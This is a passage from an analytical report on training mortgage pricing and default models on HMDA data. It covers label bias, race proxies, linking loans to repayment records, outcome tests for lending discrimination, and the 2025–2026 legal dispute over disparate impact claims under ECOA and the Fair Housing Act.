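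The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants all have a high DTI. Half of each group have large savings and would get a spread of 1.2 points, while the others would get 1.7. The data don't show savings. The lender approves all the white applicants, but only the Black applicants with savings. In the training data, half of the white borrowers and none of the Black borrowers have high-priced loans. A model with inputs that reveal race would then underestimate prices for new Black applicants without savings. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a model trained on data from biased selection can favor the group that the selection disfavored. That result assumes an unbiased label, so it may not apply if lenders also discriminated in pricing.

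The public file does show the income, DTI and LTV of many denied applicants, so an analyst can check how many of them resemble people who got loans. Where enough of them do, weighting helps. For example, if lenders approved one in four applicants of a certain type, each of those loans counts four times in training. Weighting can't help with types of applicants whom lenders never approved. It also fails if the denials depended on something missing from the file, such as credit scores.

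### Stand-ins for the credit score

Without credit scores, two applicants with the same income, DTI and LTV get the same prediction even if one has a score of 800 and the other 640. The model relies on whatever inputs tend to go with good or bad credit, and many of those also differ by race. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants for conventional purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022:

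| Average | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $204,500 | $143,600 |
| LTV | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| DTI | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Minority share of the census tract's population | 27.2% | 57.7% |

Location differs the most by race, so a developer who adds the census tract to make up for missing credit scores also gives the model a good deal of information about race.

More inputs normally make a model better at predicting its label, but they can make it worse at predicting what the developer cares about, as happens with the simulated middling borrowers. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

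| Inputs | Error against the recorded label | Error against the rate sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk tier and neighborhood | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, work out when this happens. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $X$ the other inputs, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction of the label from all the inputs, including the doubtful one. If

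$$\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y \mid X) \le 0$$

then leaving out the doubtful input gives predictions of $Y$ that are at least as good. In a simpler version of the rule, developers should drop an input if it raises the chance of the label but lowers the chance of the true outcome among people who are otherwise alike, or the reverse.

The main example is a model that predicts arrests. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

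The rule is hard to apply to HMDA data, which contain no true outcome to compare with the label. An analyst has to assume how location relates to risk, or obtain data on repayment. An easier step is to measure how well the inputs predict race by training a second model on them. An AUC near 0.5 means they predict race little better than chance. The analyst can then drop one input at a time and see how far each model's AUC falls. An input that adds little to predictions of price but a lot to predictions of race is a good one to remove. A lender can also add the actual credit scores and see which inputs lose their influence.

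### Inputs that depend on the price

Borrowers and loan officers settle several of the model's inputs (the loan amount, LTV, term and introductory rate period) together with the price, so these inputs are not facts about the applicant.

DTI depends on the loan's interest rate as well as the applicant's finances, because it includes the payment on the new mortgage. The couple with the $280,000 loan pay $1,934 a month at 7.375 percent, and their DTI is 40 percent. At 6.375 percent they would pay $1,747, and their DTI would be 37.5 percent. In a model, a high DTI may predict a high price partly because the higher rate raised the DTI.

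Using loan terms as model inputs can also hide steering. Suppose two borrowers have identical finances, but a loan officer offers one a fixed-rate loan with a spread of 0.8 points and the other an adjustable-rate loan with a spread of 1.6 points. A model that uses the introductory rate period as an input can predict both labels correctly. Comparing borrowers with the same inputs will not reveal the disparity, because steering gave these two borrowers different inputs.

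Using discount points as an input would cause a similar problem. They partly reflect a borrower's savings and plans, as the CFPB's *Data Spotlight* on them notes, and partly what the lender offered.

A developer can measure how much the model depends on loan terms by retraining it only on facts known before a price was quoted, such as income and existing debts. A large drop in AUC means the original model relied heavily on the terms. Lenders can also recalculate every applicant's DTI at the same interest rate, so that the loan's price no longer affects it. The loan terms are also worth testing as outcomes, for example by checking whether Black borrowers get adjustable loans more often than white borrowers with similar finances.

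### Recognizing the product instead of the borrower

Because insurance premiums and fixed fees push some kinds of loans over the cutoff, a model can do well just by recognizing which product the lender sold. Take a sample of 1,000 loans, of which 200 are FHA loans and 800 are conventional. Suppose 40 percent of the FHA loans and 3 percent of the conventional loans are high-priced, roughly the shares for home purchases in late 2013. A rule that flags every FHA loan and nothing else would catch 80 of the 104 high-priced loans and correctly pass 776 of the other 896:

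$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{104} + \frac{776}{896}\right) \approx 0.82$$

This rule uses no information about the borrower's finances, yet its AUC is about the same as that of Gill and colleagues' monotonic boosting model. Their sample was more uniform than this one, so their model probably learned more than loan type. But an AUC of 0.8 on a mixed sample isn't evidence that a model captures credit risk.

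Mixing loan types also confuses comparisons between racial groups. In 2023, Hispanic homebuyers paid $9,080 in upfront loan costs and white homebuyers paid $5,911, according to National Mortgage News, perhaps because Hispanic borrowers use FHA loans more. In the 2022 data, some racial disparities in approvals, loan sizes and fees shrank or disappeared among FHA loans, according to *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Mortgage Market Activity and Trends*.

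A developer can detect the problem by comparing the full model with one that uses only loan type, loan size and property type. If the two have similar AUCs, the borrower's finances add little predictive power. Calculating the AUC within each loan type is also a good check. A better label might mark the most expensive tenth among loans of the same type, size, term and quarter. This would remove much of the mechanical effect, but the label would still reflect what lenders chose to charge.

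### Training on one year and predicting another

Gill and colleagues' results for 2018 loans don't indicate how well their models would work on 2025 loans. Since 2018, the FHA has cut its premiums and the CFPB has changed the source of its benchmark rates. In 2023, average rates on a standard type of 30-year loan to prime borrowers rose from 6.238 to 7.169 percent, according to the CFPB's *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024). The share of home purchase borrowers who paid discount points rose from 29.5 percent in January 2019 to 60.7 percent in September 2023, according to American Banker. Lending grew by 16.7 percent in 2025, mostly because of refinancing and larger loan balances, according to Nossuli's *The Mortgage Market is Growing. Don’t Confuse That With Recovery*.

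Even if a model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, its flags mean something different when the share of high-priced loans changes. For the explainable neural network, with a sensitivity of 59.4 percent and a specificity of 89.8 percent, the effect would be:

| Share of loans that are high-priced | Share of flagged loans that are high-priced |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 59% |

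The predicted probabilities also become wrong. If the high-priced share changes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ and nothing else changes, a developer can correct an old score $s$ to a new score $s'$ with

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If the share of high-priced loans falls from 10 to 5 percent, an old score of 0.20 should be corrected to 0.11. A lender that kept the old cutoff without correcting the scores would flag many borrowers whose real probability was about half what it intended.

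The correction fails if the relationship between the inputs and the price has changed too. For example, a cut in FHA premiums lowers the spread on FHA loans but not on conventional ones. To check for this, a developer can run the 2018 model on the FFIEC's 2025 snapshot and compare the average predicted probability with the actual high-priced share for each loan type and racial group. If the two differ, the model needs retraining on newer loans. Developers would also do better to train on earlier years and test on a later one from the start, since that is how a lender would use the model.

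### What the label is good for

The high-priced label is useful because anyone can download the data and repeat an analysis, and because it identifies loans that hurt borrowers financially. On a $280,000 loan, 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark costs the borrower roughly $4,200 in the first year. Some of these borrowers could have found a cheaper loan.

For teaching, HMDA data compare well with the usual alternatives. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 500 articles and found that the most popular datasets were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It criticizes these datasets for their age, contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes. Adult comes from a 1994 survey, and many researchers have used German Credit to study sex discrimination even though it doesn't reliably record sex. HMDA data are current, cover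 millions of loans, and record race and sex for most borrowers. Students can also learn from the faults of the high-priced label.

The high-priced label records past pricing, so it is a poor target for a lender that wants to price fairly. It works best for studying what lenders did, for example when investigating whether a lender priced unfairly.

| Use | Does it survive the faults? | Conditions |
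|---|---|---|
| Approving applicants or setting prices | No | The remedies above are only partial |
| Teaching and comparing methods | Yes | Describe the task as predicting price, not creditworthiness |
| Screening for steering into costly loans | Yes, as a first step | Leave the loan type and terms out of the controls |
| Auditing a lender's prices | Yes, as a supplement | Test the rate spread as well, and compare loans of the same type |
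| Tracking expensive lending over time | Yes, with care | Use one cutoff and separate the loan types |

To screen a lender for steering, an analyst could train a model to predict high-priced loans among the lender's white borrowers, using income and other facts that don't depend on the loan, and then apply it to the lender's Black borrowers. If the model predicts 60 high-priced loans among 500 Black borrowers and the lender made 95, the 35 extra loans are a reason to request credit scores and read the files. The analyst leaves loan type and terms out of this model because steering happens through them. A second model can include them to test whether the excess comes from the products that Black borrowers received or from the prices they paid within each product.

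## Predicting default instead of price

Default is a more natural target for a credit model than price because it records what the borrower did rather than what the lender charged. But HMDA records stop at closing, and the files that track loans afterward usually omit the borrower's race. Researchers who need both race and default have to match each loan's records across two files.

### Linking race to repayment

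Freddie Mac's *Single Family Loan-Level Dataset* is free for research and covers about 55 million mortgages made between January 1999 and September 2025, with monthly payment records. Fannie Mae publishes a similar file, as does Ginnie Mae, the government corporation that guarantees securities backed by FHA loans. None of these files shares a loan number with HMDA.

*A New Loan-Level Data Set* (Liu, 2021) explains how to match HMDA loans to Fannie Mae's loan file using only public data. For each HMDA loan sold to Fannie Mae, Liu looked in the file for a loan with the same location, lender, purpose, occupancy and number of borrowers, and an amount within 2 percent. For later years, the interest rate also had to match. If a loan had several candidates, Liu kept the one closest in amount and discarded any match that still had duplicates. Fannie Mae identifies only large lenders, so Liu then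 tried to match the remaining loans without the lender's name.

FHA loans needed an extra step because Ginnie Mae reports their locations only by state. Liu first linked the Ginnie Mae records to another FHA file with more precise locations, then linked the result to HMDA, losing loans at each step.

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) used a simpler match for 30-year fixed-rate loans from 2018. They kept a loan only if its combination of five characteristics appeared exactly once in each file.

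| Match | Characteristics compared | Loans matched | Share of such loans in HMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2015–2019 | Amount, metropolitan area, 3-digit ZIP code, state, lender, purpose, occupancy, number of borrowers, later the interest rate | 8,154,065 | 59% |
| Liu: FHA, 2015–2019 | County, 5-digit ZIP code, purpose, year, amount, lender, later the interest rate | 1,376,241 | 25% |
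| Fang and colleagues: Freddie Mac, 2018 | 3-digit ZIP code, occupancy, purpose, balance, interest rate | 16,250 | Not reported |

Some kinds of loans are more likely than others to go unmatched. If two neighbors took out identical loans in the same month, nobody can tell which repayment record belongs to which borrower, so both loans drop out. This happens most often to ordinary loans in populous areas. HMDA data also identify the buyer of a loan only if the lender sold it in the calendar year it was made, so many loans from December are missing.

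The public HMDA file has contained rounded loan amounts since 2018, which makes small loans harder to match. Liu's 2 percent tolerance allows a match for a $280,000 loan reported as $285,000 but not for a $100,000 loan reported as $105,000. Widening the tolerance would keep more small loans but create more duplicates and false matches.

Liu groups loans by county, type, size, purpose and year, and corrects for some of these losses by giving more weight to loans in groups that matched less often. After weighting, 7.3 percent of the borrowers are Black, compared with 7.2 percent in HMDA. The weights can't correct for differences between matched and unmatched loans in the same group, such as a tendency for riskier borrowers to go unmatched.

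False matches also attach one borrower's race to another's repayment. Suppose 6 percent of Black borrowers and 3 percent of white borrowers default, but a tenth of the loans labeled as going to Black borrowers actually went to white borrowers. The measured default rate for Black borrowers will be 5.7 percent, so the gap will look smaller than it is.

Government researchers have better data. More than a decade ago, the Federal Reserve matched HMDA records to borrowers' credit records, which allowed it to compare repayment by minority status. The Philadelphia Fed has an online tool that uses mortgage servicing records and the confidential HMDA file for 2004 through 2023. The National Mortgage Database follows a random 5% sample of the first mortgages in the files of the credit bureau Experian. Only approved users can see the database, and the contract with Experian forbids using it for enforcement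 against a particular lender (Avery, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *National Mortgage Database Technical Documentation*).

### Who gains from a better prediction

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied what happens when lenders replace a traditional default model with machine learning. They linked HMDA data to servicing records for loans made from 2009 to 2013, and counted a borrower as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

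The random forest predicted default somewhat better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to get a lower predicted risk from the new model. Fuster and colleagues then simulated a market in which competing lenders set interest rates from these predictions. Machine learning expanded credit overall but widened the differences in rates between racial groups and among borrowers of the same group.

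Two mechanisms could produce this result. The new model might infer race from combinations of other inputs and use it to predict default, which is called *triangulation*. Or it might simply be more *flexible*, and so better at capturing how debt or income relates to default.

A more flexible model can widen a gap even if it learns nothing about race. Suppose 3,000 borrowers are divided equally among three levels of debt, and default is common only at the highest level. A traditional model that fits a straight line will predict a slightly wrong default rate at each level.

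| Debt | Actual default rate, and flexible prediction | Straight-line prediction | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | 0.5% | 925 | 75 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 940 | 60 |
| High | 4.0% | 3.5% | 835 | 165 |

The flexible model lowers predicted risk only for borrowers with medium debt, who make up 35 percent of white borrowers but 20 percent of Black borrowers. The gap in average predicted risk between the two groups therefore grows from 0.50 to 0.72 percentage points, even though debt is the only input and the flexible model's predictions are exactly right.

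To separate the mechanisms in real data, Fuster and colleagues added race as an input to the simpler model. If the random forest did better mainly by inferring race, this addition should have produced much of the same improvement. They concluded that flexibility explained most of the changes. If they are right, removing inputs that reveal race would undo little of the widening.

The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about competition. The simulation also covers loans made when lenders were unusually cautious after the 2008 crisis. Lenders now serve a different mix of borrowers, so the size of the effect may have changed.

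### Linked data in 2026

Fang and colleagues studied how much a rejected applicant would have to change for a default model to approve them. They measured this "effort" as the smallest weighted change in facts such as income, debt and credit score that would bring the applicant up to the model's cutoff. They compared women with men but did not test race, although HMDA records it. Only 9,195 of the 16,250 matched loans listed the borrower as simply male or female.

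The two groups looked about equally risky. About 6.9 percent of the women and 6.8 percent of the men defaulted, and their average credit scores were 743 and 744. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.72 and could approve both groups at nearly equal rates. According to the authors, the women it rejected were still farther from the cutoff than the men it rejected, which they call "masked inequality".

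The evidence for the gap is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the men's and women's effort distributions averaged 0.125 over five runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.093. Even two random samples from the same population would show some distance. The other distance measures reported describe the same five runs and also vary a lot.

Fang and colleagues also had no data on rejected applicants, because Freddie Mac's file contains only loans that lenders made. They instead treated borrowers with a high predicted risk of default as if a lender had turned them down, and they acknowledge this. Their method may still be useful to a lender that has records of real denials and a much larger sample.

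### The outcome test

With linked data, analysts can also test past lending decisions by their results, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender holds Black applicants to a stricter standard, the weakest Black applicants it approves should default less often than the weakest white ones. Unlike a denial regression, this test doesn't require the analyst to observe everything the lender considered.

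The test is about *marginal* borrowers, those who only just qualified. Analysts often compare the average default rates of everyone approved instead, because averages are easy to calculate, but this can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a lender can judge each applicant's risk of default perfectly, and gets these applications:

| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
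| 2% | 700 | 300 |
| 6% | 200 | 300 |
| 10% | 100 | 400 |

A fair lender might approve everyone with a default risk of up to 10 percent, while a discriminating lender might apply that limit to white applicants but reject Black applicants whose risk is above 6 percent.

| Default rate among approved borrowers | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Fair lender, average | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Fair lender, marginal | 10% | 10% |
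| Discriminating lender, average | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Discriminating lender, marginal | 10% | 6% |

Average default rates make the fair lender look heavily biased against white applicants. They make the discriminating lender look slightly biased against white applicants too, although it rejected 400 Black applicants whom it would have approved if they were white. The averages mislead because Black applicants in this example more often have risks near the cutoff. The marginal default rates give the right answer for both lenders. The average default rates cited by critics of the Boston Fed study therefore could not settle on their own whether lenders had discriminated.

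Finding the marginal borrowers is difficult, since no file marks them. One approach is to look for a time when a lender relaxed its standards for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole communities. Banks tend to lend more just before an examination, and the extra borrowers are probably those who would otherwise have narrowly missed approval. Their default rate is

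$$\text{marginal default rate} = \frac{\text{extra defaults}}{\text{extra approvals}}$$

For example, suppose a bank gets 10,000 comparable applications from each group in an ordinary period and again before an examination:

| | White: approved | White: defaulted | Black: approved | Black: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 9,000 | 270 | 8,000 | 400 |
| Before the examination | 9,200 | 290 | 8,200 | 412 |

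The average default rate in the ordinary period is 3 percent for white borrowers and 5 percent for Black borrowers. The marginal default rate is 10 percent (20/200) for white borrowers and 6 percent (12/200) for Black borrowers, which suggests that the bank had held Black applicants to a stricter standard.

Blattner and Nelson used marginal borrowers to measure how much lenders know about risk, not to test for discrimination. If a lender had no useful information, its marginal and average borrowers would default equally often. Testing for discrimination with the same data would also require assuming that the examination changed only how many people the bank approved. If the bank also marketed its loans to new customers, the extra borrowers may not be the ones it used to reject.

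### Missing defaults

Denied applicants have no repayment record for the mortgage, just as they have no price. Blattner and Nelson got around this by looking at applicants' other debts. In TransUnion credit records for 2009 to 2017, they identified mortgage applications from lenders' credit inquiries and assumed a rejection if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. They checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line within two years of applying.

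More than 90 percent of applicants had at least one other loan, and missed payments on those loans predicted mortgage default well among people who got a mortgage. Using missed payments as a proxy for default among denied applicants is better than dropping those applicants from the data, but it requires credit records that HMDA doesn't contain. The proxy can also be wrong, since someone may keep up a car loan to get to work while falling behind on a mortgage, or the reverse.

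The training data also leave out people who never apply. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) reports a median credit score of 743 for white people and 604 for Black people, a much larger gap than in samples of mortgage applicants or borrowers. A default model built from mortgage data is therefore trained on few people with the low scores that are common in the wider population, and its predictions for them are less reliable.

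Default also takes time to observe. With payment records through September 2025, a developer who counts defaults within three years can use only loans made by September 2022.

### Prices and local shocks

A lender's past pricing affects default labels, because higher payments make default more likely. The couple with the $280,000 loan pay $187 a month more at 7.375 percent than they would at 6.375 percent. Suppose 3 percent of similar borrowers default at the lower rate and 4 percent at the higher one. If a lender overcharged borrowers on the east side of town by that one point, a model that uses location will predict a default rate one-third higher for new east-side applicants, and the lender can cite the model to justify charging them more.

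Fang and colleagues even used the interest rate as an input to their default model, although a lender doesn't yet have a final rate when deciding whether to make a loan.

Some defaults are weak evidence about the borrower. When a factory closes or a flood damages a town, careful borrowers fall behind too, and a model trained on data from those years may keep rating the town as risky after jobs return. Falling house prices have a similar effect, because borrowers in trouble can no longer sell for enough to repay the loan. National events can distort a whole sample. Fang and colleagues warn that the 2018 loans they studied were still being repaid during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many borrowers could postpone payments and the reporting of missed payments was disrupted.

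A developer can check for the effect of local shocks by testing the model on regions left out of training. Comparing borrowers with similar risk who got different prices is harder, but it can show how much of the default gap comes from the price.

### When credit records say less

Even perfect data on who defaulted would not make the inputs equally informative for all applicants. Blattner and Nelson linked the credit records to marketing data and estimated each person's race or ethnicity from name and address. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less well for minority applicants, with an AUC 7 percent lower than for other applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants, the AUC was 9 percent lower than for the rest.

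A score with more noise hurts strong applicants, because a lender that knows the score is unreliable will give it less weight. In a simple version of their model, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{group average} + w \times (\text{score} - \text{group average}), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality and $\sigma_n$ is the spread of the noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise has a spread 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If $\sigma_q$ is 1 and $\sigma_n$ is 0.5 for one group and 1.1 for the other, $w$ is 0.80 and 0.45. Two applicants who both score 2 points above their group's average then get estimates of 1.6 and 0.9 points above it. A lender that requires 1 point will approve the first and deny the second. Noise has the opposite effect on weak applicants,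 whose estimates move up toward the average.

Scoring models may be less accurate for minority applicants because they fit the majority best. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight, barely narrowed the difference in accuracy, and more advanced algorithms didn't help either.

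Differences in credit records explained the accuracy gap better. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, a short credit history, only one type of loan or an earlier default, all of which make future default harder to predict. These differences accounted for about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no recorded defaults, perhaps because some lenders don't report missed payments to the credit bureaus, or because these borrowers' finances are less predictable.

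In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for both groups cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders should have approved, given their true risk. The simulation covers approvals but not interest rates, so it doesn't measure the effect of better records on the gap in what borrowers pay.

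## Which federal and state laws allow a disparate impact claim

A racial gap in a model's approvals or prices can support a disparate impact claim only under a law that covers unintended effects. The Fair Housing Act and the laws of several states cover them in mortgage lending, but whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does is disputed. Federal agencies have largely given up disparate impact claims, but borrowers and states can still bring them.

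### The wording that courts look for

Disparate impact began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements disqualified Black applicants far more often than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII whether or not the company meant to discriminate.

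The Court has since examined each statute separately for language about an action's consequences as well as its motive. The table draws on the statutes and cases discussed in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

| Provision | Key words | Does it allow disparate impact claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(a)(2) (jobs) | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes (1971) |
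| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(2) | The same words | Yes (2005) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(1) | "otherwise discriminate against any individual" | No (2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 804(a) (sales and rentals) | "otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling" | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805(a) (home loans) | "discriminate against any person in making available such a transaction" | Yes (2015) |
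| ECOA, section 701(a) (all credit) | "discriminate against any applicant" | The Supreme Court has not decided |

ECOA's wording resembles both section 4(a)(1) of the age discrimination law and section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which Supreme Court justices have read in opposite ways. Much of the current dispute is about which provision is the better comparison.

### The Fair Housing Act

In the 2015 case *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a Dallas nonprofit alleged that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

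The majority relied heavily on the words "otherwise make unavailable" in section 804(a). It also noted that Congress amended the act in 1988, after all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had accepted disparate impact claims. One of the act's exemptions lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools would hardly need that exemption if only intentional discrimination were illegal.

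Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. As NCLC notes, that includes second mortgages and home equity lines, so the act covers nearly every loan in a HMDA file. A borrower can sue within two years or complain to HUD within one year. The Justice Department can sue over a pattern of violations.

HUD also has a regulation on how to prove these claims. It issued the regulation in 2013 and replaced it in 2020 with a stricter version, which a federal court in Massachusetts blocked before it took effect. HUD restored the original approach in 2023, but on January 14, 2026, it proposed to repeal the regulation. Anyone preparing a case should check whether the repeal is final, but the claim exists either way. The Supreme Court was interpreting the statute, and an agency can't overrule that interpretation by withdrawing a regulation. Without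 the regulation, courts would have to rely on their own precedents for who must prove what.

A bigger threat to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act is that the Supreme Court could overturn its 2015 decision allowing them. Three of the five justices in the majority had left by 2022, and a lender that loses a disparate impact case could ask the Court to reconsider. Lower courts have to follow the decision unless the Court overturns it.

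### From the effects test to the 2026 rule

When the Federal Reserve revised Regulation B, which implements ECOA, in 1977, it wrote that the act's history showed that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. It relied mainly on a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts and agencies that they "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". In 1985 the Federal Reserve added an official commentary that explained the test, including the lender's defense of business need. In 1994 the Justice Department, HUD and six other federal bodies jointly endorsed disparate impact claims under ECOA.

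On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which committed the federal government to eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review those already pending. But an executive order can't amend a statute or stop a borrower from suing.

The CFPB proposed its change to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged and published the final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. A neutral criterion violates the act only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic, "designed or applied with the intention of" helping or harming people because of that characteristic.

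Suppose a developer adds the applicant's census tract to a credit model, and the model then approves fewer Black applicants. The lender has committed disparate treatment if the developer chose the tract because it correlates with race. But if the developer chose it only to improve the predictions, the lender has not violated ECOA under the CFPB's reading, even if a model without the tract would have predicted default just as well. Few developers write down a discriminatory motive, so few ECOA claims against models that leave race out will succeed under this reading.

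### The case for and against the CFPB's reading

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA's text does not mention effects. The statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, with no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect" or "otherwise make unavailable". According to the CFPB, the Federal Reserve did not look for such language in 1977 and relied only on committee reports.

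The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a nonprofit that has sued to overturn the rule, replies that "on the basis of" does refer to effects. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NFHA points out that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate without intent. Congress knew that case when it wrote ECOA. But the phrase is also a normal way to describe intentional discrimination, and the CFPB notes that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. The argument from this wording seems too weak to settle the question for either side.

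Critics have a stronger argument in section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act. It covers the same mortgages as ECOA and also bans discrimination without mentioning effects, and the Supreme Court has held that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB responds that this reading of section 805(a) is supported by nearby provisions that ECOA lacks, namely the exemption for appraisers in the same section and the effects wording in section 804(a), just before it. ECOA has exemptions too, but the CFPB reads them all as permitting what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as considering age in a statistically sound scoring system.

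That distinction is reasonable, though the CFPB concedes that Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote section 805(a). The Supreme Court also said little about why section 805(a) allows these claims. It cited a school funding case, *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), in which the Court applied the same standard to both halves of a sentence in a statute, though only one half mentioned effects. ECOA has no neighboring phrase about effects, so a court could accept *Inclusive Communities* in full and still side with the CFPB.

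Commenters also pointed to ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argued that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The CFPB replied that the rule may just distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. The text fits both readings, but the commenters cited a debate in which some House members objected that the provision would rule out punitive damages in disparate impact cases, which suggests that those members expected such cases.

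The act's legislative history supports the critics more clearly than its text does. Congress extended the act's ban to race in 1976, when it reenacted the whole statute, so that year's committee reports are contemporary evidence on racial discrimination. Some supporters of the rule discount the reports because Congress had written the basic ban two years earlier. The CFPB objects more persuasively that Congress votes on statutes, not on committee reports.

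Both sides also draw conclusions from what Congress did later. Bills in 1995 and 1997 would have stopped plaintiffs from relying on statistical disparities without evidence of intent, and neither passed. NFHA sees this as a sign that Congress accepted the effects test. Bills fail for many reasons, though, and the CFPB cites a Supreme Court warning against reading approval into inaction. It also contrasts the nine appeals courts that had agreed on the Fair Housing Act by 1988 with the thin record on ECOA:

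| Appeals court | Case | Position on disparate impact under ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | *Miller v. American Express* (1982) | Accepted, with little discussion |
| Fifth Circuit | *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) | Accepted, with little discussion; the Supreme Court vacated the decision on other grounds |
| Sixth Circuit | *Midkiff v. Adams County Regional Water District* (2005) | Assumed without deciding |
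| D.C. Circuit | *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006) | Assumed without deciding, and noted the lack of effects wording |

The last disagreement is about the consequences of allowing disparate impact claims. The CFPB worries that lenders facing these claims will adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race, which it thinks could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents answered that the CFPB gave no example of a lender doing this, and that lending to one person doesn't prevent lending to another. They also argued that disparate impact matters most for automated models, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that disparate impact rules may burden AI developers and so limit the use of models to expand credit, and that policy can't override the statute in any case.

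The CFPB has the stronger argument from the statute's text, while its critics have the stronger argument from history and half a century of consistent practice. The outcome will probably depend on how much weight judges give to each, and the current Supreme Court usually gives the text the most weight.

### The lawsuits, and what courts may now decide

NFHA sued in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026, with another nonprofit, Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies test lenders' models for discrimination and say lenders have cut back on this work because of the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders have been operating under it since July. Both sides want a decision without a trial. The CFPB's last brief is due on January 12, 2027, so a ruling before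 then is unlikely.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, with lawyers from NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund. As Rouzer explains, the suit also challenges two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

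Either court could cancel the rule without deciding what ECOA means. NFHA argues, for example, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. A win on those grounds would restore the old text of Regulation B but leave the CFPB free to propose the change again.

Even the CFPB's old rule would no longer settle whether a borrower can bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA. Until 2024, judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to find the best reading themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concludes that borrowers can still sue under ECOA and argue that the CFPB's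 interpretation is wrong.

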